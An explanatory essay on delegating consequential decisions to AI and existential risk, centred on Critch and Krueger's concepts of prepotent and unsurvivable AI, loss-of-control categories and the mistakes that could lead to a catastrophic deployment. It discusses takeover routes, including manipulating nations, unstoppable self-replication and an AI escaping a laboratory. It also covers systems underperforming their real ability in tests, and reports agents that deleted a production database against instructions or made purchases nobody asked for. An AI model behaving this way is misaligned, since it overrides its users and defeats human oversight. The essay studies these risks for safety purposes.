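# Delegating consequential decisions to AI systems and existential risk

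## What does it mean to delegate a consequential decision to an AI system?

People delegate to an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they give it responsibility for a task or decision they would otherwise handle themselves. A company might delegate a task, such as sorting customers' emails, while a hospital might delegate a decision, such as which patients to admit first, where patients suffer if the software chooses badly. Researchers who study existential risk are interested in delegation because some of them think humanity could lose control of its future by handing over one responsibility after another, even if no machine turns hostile.

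The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk broadly, as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research directions for computer scientists, considers only extinction, because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. This narrower definition excludes a world in which people continue to live comfortably while machines permanently make every important decision, though such a world could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

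Alignment is the degree to which a system behaves in accordance with the values or intentions of those it serves. Those it serves may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and a system can serve one of them well and another badly. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running programs, sending messages or operating equipment, with little step-by-step direction. Critch and Krueger mostly use the broader term "AI system", which they define as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so their argument covers both a simple decision tool and a group of many interacting agents.

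*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as assigning parts of a job to others and also transferring authority and responsibility, with someone accountable for the outcome. The framework normally excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine.

A decision is consequential if getting it wrong would have effects that are severe, widespread or hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues include severity (which they call "criticality") and reversibility among the task characteristics a delegator should weigh. For example, drafting an email is easy to undo, but sending it, deleting a database or executing a trade is not. Their list doesn't include breadth, but Critch gives a reason to add it in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential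 Safety*. He points out that if a disaster destroys half of humanity, the other half can still notice and respond. An error that reaches everybody at once leaves nobody to respond. All three criteria are matters of degree (nobody can unsend an email, but most emails matter little), and extinction is the extreme case of each.

### Five degrees of delegation

Suppose that a company operates the electricity grid for a region of five million people and uses an AI agent in its control room. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a major line fails on a hot evening, the remaining lines may become overloaded, and the operator may have to deliberately cut off some districts to save the rest of the network, which engineers call load shedding. Choosing the districts is a consequential decision because it can cause irreversible harm. People who depend on medical equipment at home can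 die, even if the power returns within hours or days, and a bad choice can black out the whole region.

The company could delegate that decision to any of five degrees:

1. The agent advises. It lists the options with a forecast for each, and an engineer picks one and operates the switches.
2. The agent acts after approval. It prepares the switching order and sends it once an engineer has approved it.
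3. The agent acts unless vetoed. The order appears on a screen with a two-minute countdown and goes out at zero unless an engineer cancels it.
4. The agent acts alone within limits. It may cut up to 50 megawatts for up to half an hour without asking, and engineers read the log afterwards. Its limits consist of permissions, that is, authorisations to use particular switches in particular ways.
5. The agent sets the goals or authorises other agents. It decides how much risk of a blackout is worth accepting for cheaper fuel, or it commissions further agents to run the batteries and power stations and fixes their limits.

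Moving from approval to veto means that an order goes ahead if the engineer doesn't respond. If the engineer has left the room, an order that would have waited on the screen for approval now goes out, and the districts lose power. A veto can still be safer, because waiting ten minutes on an overloaded grid can bring down the network, so an operator can have good reason to prefer it. Once the agent acts alone within limits, the engineers no longer decide individual cases. They review decisions after the agent has carried them out, when they can only correct future ones.

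The fifth degree adds a problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Current AI models comply with nearly any instruction that does not conflict with their safety training or system instructions. If the grid agent tells a second agent to "hold the battery reserve", and the second passes that on to a third, a small misreading at the first step can pass down the chain unquestioned and leave the batteries full during the emergency they exist for. Weighing the risk of a blackout against the price of fuel is also already a moral decision. Tomašev and colleagues remark that people would have to trust fully autonomous agents with such decisions, and may never choose to do so.

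### Why Critch and Krueger start from delegation

Critch and Krueger begin with people who want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems, whereas many accounts of dangerous AI begin with how intelligent the machine might become or what it might want. Describing the same relation as assistance that the system gives to humans would assume that the system has a perspective, and they want arguments that hold whether or not it has one. They therefore treat humans as "the primary seat of agency", which also keeps attention on people as responsible and accountable for the systems to which they delegate. For example, after a bad blackout on a power grid managed by an AI system, an investigator who thinks this way would ask who allowed the system to cut power to customers on its own, and what they knew about it at the time. Critch and Krueger's main concern is prepotent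 AI, which roughly means AI whose transformation of the world humanity could not stop. Starting with humans suits this concern because such a system need not be a single agent with a plan.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives a more political reason. Human societies already run on delegation, between people and between institutions, and people resist the accumulation of power in one place. He therefore expects powerful AI to arrive mostly as services that take over particular responsibilities. In his hypothetical example, Microsoft uses a model from OpenAI to summarise thousands of customer emails. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summary and Microsoft for what it then builds, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Critch thinks delegation guards against one kind of existential risk, the centralisation of power. He also thinks the diffusion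 of responsibility that comes with delegation is likely to remain the main source of existential risk, since commercial incentives do little to correct it. He would like a definition of a single delegation step done correctly, such that an economy could repeat the step many times and still preserve human existence and welfare.

Decisions may pass to an AI system without anyone choosing to hand them over, although this framing suggests that someone did. If engineers in the control room receive good advice for a year, they may stop reading past the first option on the list. The company has then moved from advice to nearly automatic action without anyone authorising the change. Treating humans as the agents in such a case is a choice about how to describe it, and leaves open how much power they still have.

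### Comprehension, instruction and control

According to Critch and Krueger, successful delegation depends on three human capabilities, which Critch explains with two people, Alice and Bob. Before Alice delegates to Bob, she has to understand what he can and cannot do (comprehension). She has to be able to explain what she wants from him (instruction). She also has to be able to take the job back if their communication turns out to have gone wrong (control). Critch acknowledges that there may be others.

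Comprehension is the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Suppose the grid company tested its agent on three summers of ordinary evenings and was pleased with the results. None of those evenings included a storm that knocked out the meters in the northern districts, and nobody at the company knows that the agent's forecasting software treats a meter that stops reporting as zero demand. In the first such storm, the software forecasts no demand in the north, and the agent routes electricity elsewhere. The engineers gave the agent a sensible instruction and could have switched it off, but they delegated a situation in which they had no idea what it would do.

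Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether through typed commands, code or training data. Here the company tells the agent to disconnect as few customers as possible. A hospital counts as one customer but uses as much power as several hundred homes, so the agent satisfies the instruction by cutting off the hospital instead of the homes. Nothing has malfunctioned, and a better understanding of the agent's inner workings would not have fixed the instruction.

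Critch and Krueger define control as the ability to retain or regain control of a situation involving an AI system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. The simplest form is shutting the system down. They acknowledge that shutdown could count as an instruction interpreted by the laws of physics, but they treat it separately because it can override every other instruction. Their definition refers to controlling a *situation*, which can take more than stopping the system. Suppose an engineer sees a hospital lose power and shuts down the AI agent balancing the grid. The agent stops at once, but the company cannot take over the job because it retired its manual switching desk two years ago and the staff who knew how to balance the grid by hand have left.

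### Wiener's warning about speed

That engineer saw the hospital lose power while there was still time to act. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), worried about machines that would not leave people that time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before they understand what it is doing, and their criticism then comes too late to help, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop the car.

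An off switch does not solve this, because human control works by feedback and so requires information about when to act as well as the means to act. Wiener compares the case to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because they send back no sense of where the limbs are. With a machine that works faster than people can follow, he writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The danger depends on how fast the machine acts relative to how quickly someone who can stop it learns of a problem, so even a system that takes months to do harm can be dangerous if nobody is watching the right thing.

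Wiener concludes that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. In Critch and Krueger's terms, whoever gives up control has to get the instruction exactly right. Wiener applied this to nuclear war. A learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because by the time it had enough experience of real nuclear war, humanity would probably be gone. If the rules misstated what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as the symbolic beginning of a new way of thinking about the relationship between people and machines.

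Four months later, *Science* printed a very different opinion from the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*). Wiener had already rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, citing checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But Wiener's warning holds even if Samuel is right that machines have no will, because the bottle factory can still bankrupt its owner by doing what he asked for.

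### Formal and real authority

Wiener also observed that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have governed his less intelligent master. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and explain how different people can come to hold them. In their model a principal, such as a manager, knows enough to choose a project herself with probability $E$, and her subordinate knows enough to propose one with probability $e$. When she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. When only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing another project blindly would risk something worse. Her expected gain is $EB + (1-E)e\alpha B$, less the cost of her own investigations, where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project and $\alpha$,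 a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite. Rubber-stamping is therefore a reasonable response to ignorance if the subordinate's aims are close enough to her own, and it becomes more common when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

Suppose that in a control room emergency, an engineer can properly investigate one order in ten before the deadline, and an AI agent has a well-founded proposal nine times in ten. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she has formal authority over every case, but she decides 10 per cent on her own knowledge and accepts the agent's proposal in 81 per cent. The analogy is imperfect, because the subordinate in the model pursues perks and a career, while an AI agent's proposals may depart from the engineer's wishes for other reasons, such as a badly worded instruction. But the imbalance of information has the same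 effect in both cases. How far human approval preserves control in practice is an empirical question.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that a company that buys its AI from a vendor has delegated twice, because the vendor's training limits what the system will recommend and the company cannot change that training. Park compared one openly available model before and after such training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. The experiments measured the range of the advice, not what managers did with it. For the grid company, this suggests that if the vendor's training makes the agent unlikely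 to recommend cutting off homes early, that option may be missing from the engineer's list when she needs it.

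## What is a prepotent AI system, and why might humanity not survive one?

Critch and Krueger worry most about AI whose effects nobody could undo. By contrast, a company can usually take back a decision it handed to an AI agent, though it may have to rehire its engineers first. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as much as humanity has, and if humanity could not stop the transformation. In English, the word means very powerful or predominant. Related words in several Latin-descended languages mean overbearing or despotic, which is more specific than Critch and Krueger intend.

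### The two conditions

One condition is that the AI system must change the Earth at least as much as humans have so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. An AI agent that blacked out a continent for a month would fall far short. The change can be good or bad, so a system that rebuilt the world's cities, farms and energy supply for everybody's benefit could meet the condition, as could one that poisoned the seas.

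The other condition is that no group of humans alive at the time could reverse or stop the transformation, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement". Changing the character of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it. For example, automated factories spreading across every continent would be prepotent if people could get them to build on desert before farmland but could not halt them. If people could halt them, the factories would not be prepotent, even if the land they had already covered never recovered.

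The mention of unanimity excludes technologies that people could stop but cannot agree to stop. Coal power does not meet this condition, however much damage it does, because the world's governments could close every coal-fired power station within a few years if everybody wanted them to.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is a subset of transformative AI, which corresponds roughly to the condition about size. "Transformative AI" is an older term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates several claims that people make with the word "transformative": that AI will spread through many industries, that it will change one important domain in a practically irreversible way, or that it will alter society as much as the industrial revolution did. Only the last comes near Critch and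 Krueger's benchmark.

Practical irreversibility is also weaker than prepotence. It often comes from lock-in, where people use a technology so widely that changing course becomes extremely difficult. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear weapons as an example, since the knowledge of how to use them has permanently changed warfare. But people could still dismantle every warhead if everyone agreed to, even though the knowledge of how to build them would remain.

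A prepotent AI system is unsurvivable if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger also call such a system misaligned prepotent AI. They define misalignment by human survival because there is no settled account of what it would mean to align a system with humanity as a whole. This meaning of "misaligned" is unusually narrow, and it excludes a prepotent system that kept eight billion people alive in misery. Critch and Krueger accept that another threshold might make more sense in discussions less focused on survival.

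A *deployment event* occurs either when someone deploys a technology of one of these three kinds or when a technology already in use turns into one. Because the categories are nested, the events have to occur in order, though they can coincide:

$$T_{\text{transformative}} \le T_{\text{prepotent}} \le T_{\text{unsurvivable}}$$

Suppose that by 2040, companies run entirely by AI do most of the world's mining, manufacturing and power generation. They have transformed the world, but governments can still cut off their electricity and seize their plants. By 2055 the companies have their own power supply and can rebuild their plants faster than people can dismantle them. Humanity can no longer stop the expansion, though it may still be able to influence its direction, for instance by persuading the companies to keep their mines away from cities. In 2080 their waste gases reach a level at which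 the atmosphere can no longer be kept breathable. From then on nobody can prevent human extinction, though the last people may live for decades. None of these changes coincides with the release of a new product, and people living through them might not notice when each one happens.

### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, because humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection, and it would be surprising if that process had reached the limit of how well anything can control its physical environment. They describe three capabilities that might make an AI system prepotent.

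A *technologically autonomous* system would outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. It might build other AI systems that are prepotent, or become prepotent itself by expanding its activities until people could no more contend with them than wild animals can contend with human industry. This capability is narrower than superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A technologically autonomous system could lack wisdom and social skills. It is not obviously easier to build, though, because it would still have to far surpass any human mind in one very important field.

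Fast replication requires much less intelligence. An AI system that copied itself and consumed the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene would be prepotent more or less by definition. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that destroys a large animal by taking its cells apart to make copies of itself. The virus only has to get past the immune system, and is not more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. The analogy is good evidence that a narrow ability can destroy something far more sophisticated, but weak evidence that a machine could have such an ability. Software can copy itself in seconds, but consuming the Earth's resources takes mines, chip factories and power stations. People currently need years to build those, and could intervene in the meantime.

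The remaining capability is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's highly influential language during a time of geopolitical unrest. Hitler did not need to surpass other people in every field to have this effect, so the example supports their claim that a prepotent system need not be superintelligent. It is a weaker example of something humanity cannot stop, because other countries defeated Germany. A prepotent system would have to persuade so many people, or gain so much from those it persuaded, that no remaining coalition could resist it.

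### Why they avoid the word "superintelligence"

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, which would make it prepotent. His argument relies partly on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to seek resources and protect themselves. Critch and Krueger object that this treats AI systems as roughly rational agents. They prefer to begin with "minimum viable existential risks", specific sets of capabilities that would be dangerous whether or not the system had goals in any deep sense.

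A definition based on effects also avoids a dispute about what "superintelligence" means. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry discusses the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that the debate about AI risk rests on an incoherent term with a "comic-book prefix". Boudry's own concern is that people who speculate about superintelligence project human goals and interests onto digital systems. Neither complaint applies directly to prepotence, since a virus could be prepotent over an animal without wanting anything. But Critch and Krueger still need to explain how a machine would come to replicate or expand, and their explanation may depend on the machine having goals.

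*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post that welcomed the new vocabulary, suggests that superintelligence would arguably be an existential risk only if it were prepotent, and asks whether superintelligence without prepotence even makes sense. It does by definition, because an AI system that surpassed every human intellect but ran on a few computers would not be prepotent as long as its operators could really switch them off. Such a system could still help people to kill everyone, for example by designing a pathogen for a terrorist group. Critch and Krueger set aside risks from hazardous technologies that AI helps to invent, so prepotence covers only some of the existential risks from AI.

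Other writers deny that operators could keep such a system contained. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one school of thought that considers activating a superintelligence before solving alignment irreversible, because people could never regain control of it or change its goals. On this view, it might cover the planet with data centres and energy infrastructure, levelling cities for their materials, or capture all the Sun's light. Superintelligence and prepotence would then differ little in practice. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that a less intelligent system could become unstoppable, or that people could keep a more intelligent one confined.

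### How a system becomes prepotent after release

Prepotence depends on how strong humanity is as well as on what the AI system can do. The same system could be prepotent in a world without manual controls and independent power supplies, but not in one that has them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who describes the machines and infrastructure of the 2020s, which run on easily reprogrammable devices, as technological "dry powder" that adds to the risk of extinction from AI. A system that could take over existing machines would not have to build its own.

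People can also give a system resources it first lacked. Critch and Krueger imagine idealistic individuals setting up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Some of these corporations later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry to supply the others with raw materials. If a combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would lose the leverage of having something to trade. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent even if no single company in it was. Critch and Krueger cite a 1951 precedent from Alan Turing, who wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

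An AI system could also become unstoppable without changing, if humanity grew weaker. A war could destroy the resources or the coordination that people need to contain the system. People might also become physically and mentally weaker after machines had taken over most of their work, and those who had never run a power grid might be unable to take back control of one. A developer's judgment that a system can be stopped could therefore be correct at release but no longer hold ten years later.

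### The human fragility argument

Nothing in the definition of prepotence implies that people die. Critch and Krueger connect the two with what they call the human fragility argument, which can be set out in five steps:

1. Humans can survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, and suitable temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need the air and water to be free of many poisons. Machines can work under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
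2. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore unsurvivable for humans.
3. A prepotent AI system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
4. Unless someone has made an effort to keep the change within the human range, nothing else would reliably keep it there.
5. Deploying a prepotent AI system without any such effort would therefore probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

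Their version leaves step 4 implicit. They add that more and better coordinated effort would reduce the risk, but that it is hard to tell by how much without a rigorous theory of global human safety.

Most possible states of the Earth could not support human life, but that fact alone establishes little about whether an AI system would produce one. Most possible arrangements of the matter in a kitchen are not kitchens, yet people who cook seldom destroy theirs, because they start with a working kitchen and make limited changes. An AI system would likewise start with an Earth on which humans can live. Critch and Krueger reply, in effect, that changes compound. If a machine economy doubled its output of some gas every decade, it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if the first thirty years were harmless. The argument therefore applies better to a system that keeps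 expanding than to one that transforms the Earth once and then stops.

They also argue that even if each particular route to extinction is unlikely, the chance that some route leads there is much higher, because so many conditions have to hold at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a prepotent system had one chance in ten of violating each of the seven requirements in step 1. If the chances were independent, the probability that it would violate at least one would be

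$$1-(1-0.1)^7 \approx 0.52,$$

or slightly more than even. But they might not be independent. A system designed to keep people alive would tend to protect the air, the water and the food supply together, and the overall risk could then stay close to one in ten. A system designed with no thought for people could violate several at once. How much the number of conditions adds to the danger therefore depends on whether anyone managed to build in a general concern for survival.

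Humanity is a useful comparison because other animals have been unable to stop it. Human expansion has driven many species to extinction, but many others are still alive. One reason is that humans and other animals both need a breathable atmosphere, liquid water and moderate temperatures, so people have had some reason not to destroy these conditions. Machines share far fewer of these needs. The comparison suggests that an unstoppable transformation need not kill every weaker species, but also that other animals may have survived because they share a biology with humans that AI would lack.

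### Does it matter that developers don't choose at random?

Critch and Krueger say that an arbitrarily generated prepotent system would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But developers train AI systems for particular purposes, test them and discard versions that behave badly, so the systems they produce are not arbitrary. Critch and Krueger accept this. In their view, the chance of survival depends on which systems people are likely to build, and that depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, though they leave open how much would be enough.

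*The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, gives a reason for optimism. It disputes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. On this view, AI development resembles domestication, in which people with foresight decide which variants to keep, so the AI systems that companies build should be more like dogs than wolves.

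This is a good objection to treating the design of AI as a random draw, but it offers only limited reassurance about prepotence. Breeders domesticated animals over many generations and could cull the dangerous ones. With a prepotent system, developers might have no chance to recover from a single serious mistake. Selection also acts only on what the selector can see and cares about. Customers may reward an AI system for running a factory cheaply without anyone checking what ten thousand such factories would do to the atmosphere. Critch and Krueger think that unrecognised prepotence is especially likely to end badly, because developers who did not know that their system would become prepotent would have planned their safety work for a weaker one.

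### What the study of accidents implies

Critch and Krueger mention two bodies of work on hazardous technology that suggest different answers to whether great care could make a prepotent system safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and so tightly coupled that catastrophic failures are to be expected. Complex here means that parts interact in ways the operators do not foresee, and tightly coupled means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, Perrow's theory would predict catastrophe by default, even with competent operators and good intentions.

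Research on high-reliability organisations suggests that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident if they manage them well, which counts against the idea that complexity makes disaster inevitable. But decades are short compared with how long an unstoppable system might operate. An organisation with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without one, but only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 years. High-reliability organisations also learn from small failures, and their managers can shut a plant down when something looks wrong. With a prepotent system, people would no longer have that option, at least for the transformation as a whole.

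Perrow's theory gives a reason to avoid coupling the world's essential services through AI, and the work on reliable organisations suggests that careful management helps while people can still intervene. Neither has been tested on an operation that nobody could stop. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would run the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

### Problems with the definition

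Nobody has a way to measure prepotence. The condition about size compares a future change with the invention of farming, but the two have no common unit. The condition about stopping depends on what all humans could do if they suddenly agreed, which has never happened and can't be tested in a laboratory. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that avoiding unrecognised prepotence would require a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent. Such a theory would also have to account for AI systems that act less capable than they are. For now, the concept is more useful for describing a kind of catastrophe than for deciding which products a regulator should forbid.

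Critch and Krueger also leave "bring about" undefined. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable, did A bring that about? If so, a harmless-looking programming tool might count as unsurvivable because of something its users' software later produced. If not, a developer could truthfully certify that A will never bring about extinction, even if B causes it. They point out that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will not bring about unsurvivable conditions must first settle on a meaning.

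The claim that every unsurvivable AI system is automatically prepotent is open to question. An AI system that released a disease deadly only to humans could kill everyone while leaving the forests, oceans and climate much as they were. It would have transformed humanity's habitat as much as humanity has only if the disappearance of people counts as a change to the habitat. The claim can still hold if "transformative effects on the world" is read broadly enough to include those deaths, but they are easy to overlook because the fragility argument emphasizes physical conditions.

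A more serious gap is that the definition excludes systems that people could stop but never agree to stop. Suppose that every country depends on AI-run industry, that its pollution will kill everyone within a century, and that a coordinated shutdown would work. No country shuts down first, because its economy would collapse while the others carried on. Everyone dies, yet the industry was never prepotent, since humans could have stopped it by acting together. A policy aimed only at preventing prepotence could therefore miss it completely. Critch and Krueger recognise a related category, *extinctive* AI, for prepotent systems that lead to human extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every point along the way. They do not focus on this category, which is odd given how much Critch emphasises elsewhere harm for which nobody in particular is responsible.

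### Degrees of loss of control

Policymakers more often speak of "loss of control" than of prepotence, and they define it in several ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* refers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that the European wording could already apply to ordinary mishaps. In one, a coding system deleted a company's production database after its users told it to make no changes. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither would qualify under the report's wording, because people regained control easily. The Gladstone Action Plan, which Stix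 and colleagues also quote, describes AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", which is close to Critch and Krueger's condition about stopping.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on an event's severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

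Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see which of these categories other writers had in mind. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at 1.4 billion dollars, based on a threshold the United States government has used for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded category, and the other four were extinction scenarios, which they costed at about 550 trillion dollars. None fell below the threshold, and they conclude that incidents like the deleted database should not count as loss of control.

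Their graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but they used the same estimate for both because the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every scenario therefore has equal severity and persistence, and the graph cannot show a brief but devastating event or a mild but permanent one. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A prepotent system that kept people healthy and prosperous while permanently making their decisions would be persistent without causing much economic damage, and it has no clear place among the three degrees. Strict loss of control is therefore closer to unsurvivable AI than to prepotent AI in general.

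| Term | What defines it | Could people stop it if all agreed? | Does humanity die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Size of the change | Possibly | Not necessarily |
| Superintelligence | Intellectual ability | Disputed | Not necessarily |
| Prepotent AI | Size of the change and inability to stop it | No | Not necessarily |
| Unsurvivable AI | Conditions in which humans cannot survive | No | Yes |
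| Deviation | Minor harm, easily contained | Yes | No |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain | Yes, perhaps at great cost | No |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | No | Yes, in every scenario plotted |

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that writers on the subject, including Stix and colleagues, don't first define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is a matter of degree and depends on who has it and at what level. A town might lose control of its water supply while its country keeps control of national defence. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone can stop them from getting what they need. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence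 can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time.

Their account suggests that the concept of prepotence is limited, because it marks only the point at which humanity as a whole can no longer stop a global transformation. People could lose control of nearly everything they care about through systems that they could, in principle, switch off. They could also keep some control over their own lives under a system that they could not switch off, if it left them free to pursue their goals.

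### Could an unstoppable system be worth having?

Some people might want to build a prepotent system deliberately, to enforce a permanent worldwide ban on dangerous AI. Such a ban would need an enforcer that future governments could not overrule. An AI system powerful enough to stop any group from ever breaking the ban might itself be prepotent, in which case using it to rule out prepotent AI forever would be contradictory.

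The contradiction disappears if people accept a ban that they can repeal. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, through which governments banned the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. No unstoppable machine enforces the protocol. But a government that broke a ban on prepotent AI for a year might end the human species, which breaking the Montreal Protocol for a year would not do.

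*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes a Future of Life Institute interview in which Critch argues that human frailty is a reason not to make prepotent AI at all. Once people lose control of the world's knobs, he says, the knobs may end up in the wrong position. He grants that a powerful system could look after people without letting them control it, so he treats control and alignment as separate problems. Someone who favors building such a guardian could reply that humans can also set the knobs wrong, and that a ban they can repeal gives them repeated chances to do so. The choice depends on whether people are more likely to make a fatal error in designing a guardian they can never correct or in maintaining a ban that every later generation has to uphold.

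## What mistakes could lead people to deploy a system they cannot survive?

Almost nobody wants humanity to die out. If people ever deployed an AI system that made the Earth unsurvivable, they would probably have made a mistake beforehand. Critch and Krueger sort the possible mistakes using a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the system's developers. Anyone classifying a case stops at the first "yes":

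1. Did the system come about without any single team being primarily responsible for it? If so, the error is *uncoordinated development*.
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was or would become prepotent, so that humanity could not stop it from transforming the world? If so, it is *unrecognised prepotence*.
3. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was or would become misaligned, which here means unsurvivable? If so, it is *unrecognised misalignment*.
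4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? If so, it is *involuntary deployment*.
5. If every answer is no, the team knew what it had and let the deployment go ahead. This is *voluntary deployment*.

Uncoordinated development could produce a prepotent system from two harmless products. Suppose a company runs an online service that automatically builds and improves machine-learning programs. The service is not prepotent, because it cannot plan far ahead. A university group then publishes a free planning algorithm, and the service finds and incorporates it, which makes the combined system prepotent. Nobody tried to make the combination safe, because nobody set out to create it. Critch and Krueger, who give a similar example, add that some people in each group might see the danger and carry on anyway, much as countries keep burning fossil fuels because each benefits economically.

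Developers can fail to recognise that a system is prepotent, either before or after release. A firm might sell a system for running warehouses, pay little attention to how customers use it, and not notice when they have connected it to so many mines, ports and power stations that nobody can stop it. Or the system might already be prepotent when the firm tests it, but perform below its real ability. Critch and Krueger point out that this can happen without any scheming by the system. If developers discard every version that displays a dangerous ability, some of the surviving versions may have that ability without displaying it.

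A team could also build a system precisely because it will be unstoppable. Suppose several governments commission a system to end climate change permanently, and specify the temperature and carbon dioxide level they want. The system meets both targets using a chemical that slowly poisons the world's drinking water. The governments knew they were giving up control, but they were wrong about what the system would do.

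Involuntary deployment is easiest to imagine at a laboratory that keeps a dangerous system to study defenses against it. An employee might upload the wrong file, hackers or soldiers might steal a copy, or the system itself might develop the goal of escaping and succeed. Critch and Krueger compare an accidental release to a nuclear meltdown, for which someone is responsible even though it was unintentional.

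They suggest three motives for voluntary deployment: indifference to human survival, malice, and moral confusion. For example, a clever argument, perhaps generated by an AI system, might convince a team that replacing humanity would be progress. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch recalls AI researchers telling him that better machines will of course replace humanity and that building them is the field's job. People who accept extinction in conversation may still refuse to cause it. Critch considers deliberate destruction less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

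### Does the list cover every case?

Critch and Krueger call their decision tree exhaustive. In a formal sense it is, because every question has two possible answers and voluntary deployment covers whatever remains. But it is easy to make a classification exhaustive. In *TASRA*, a later classification of AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) note that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive but useless.

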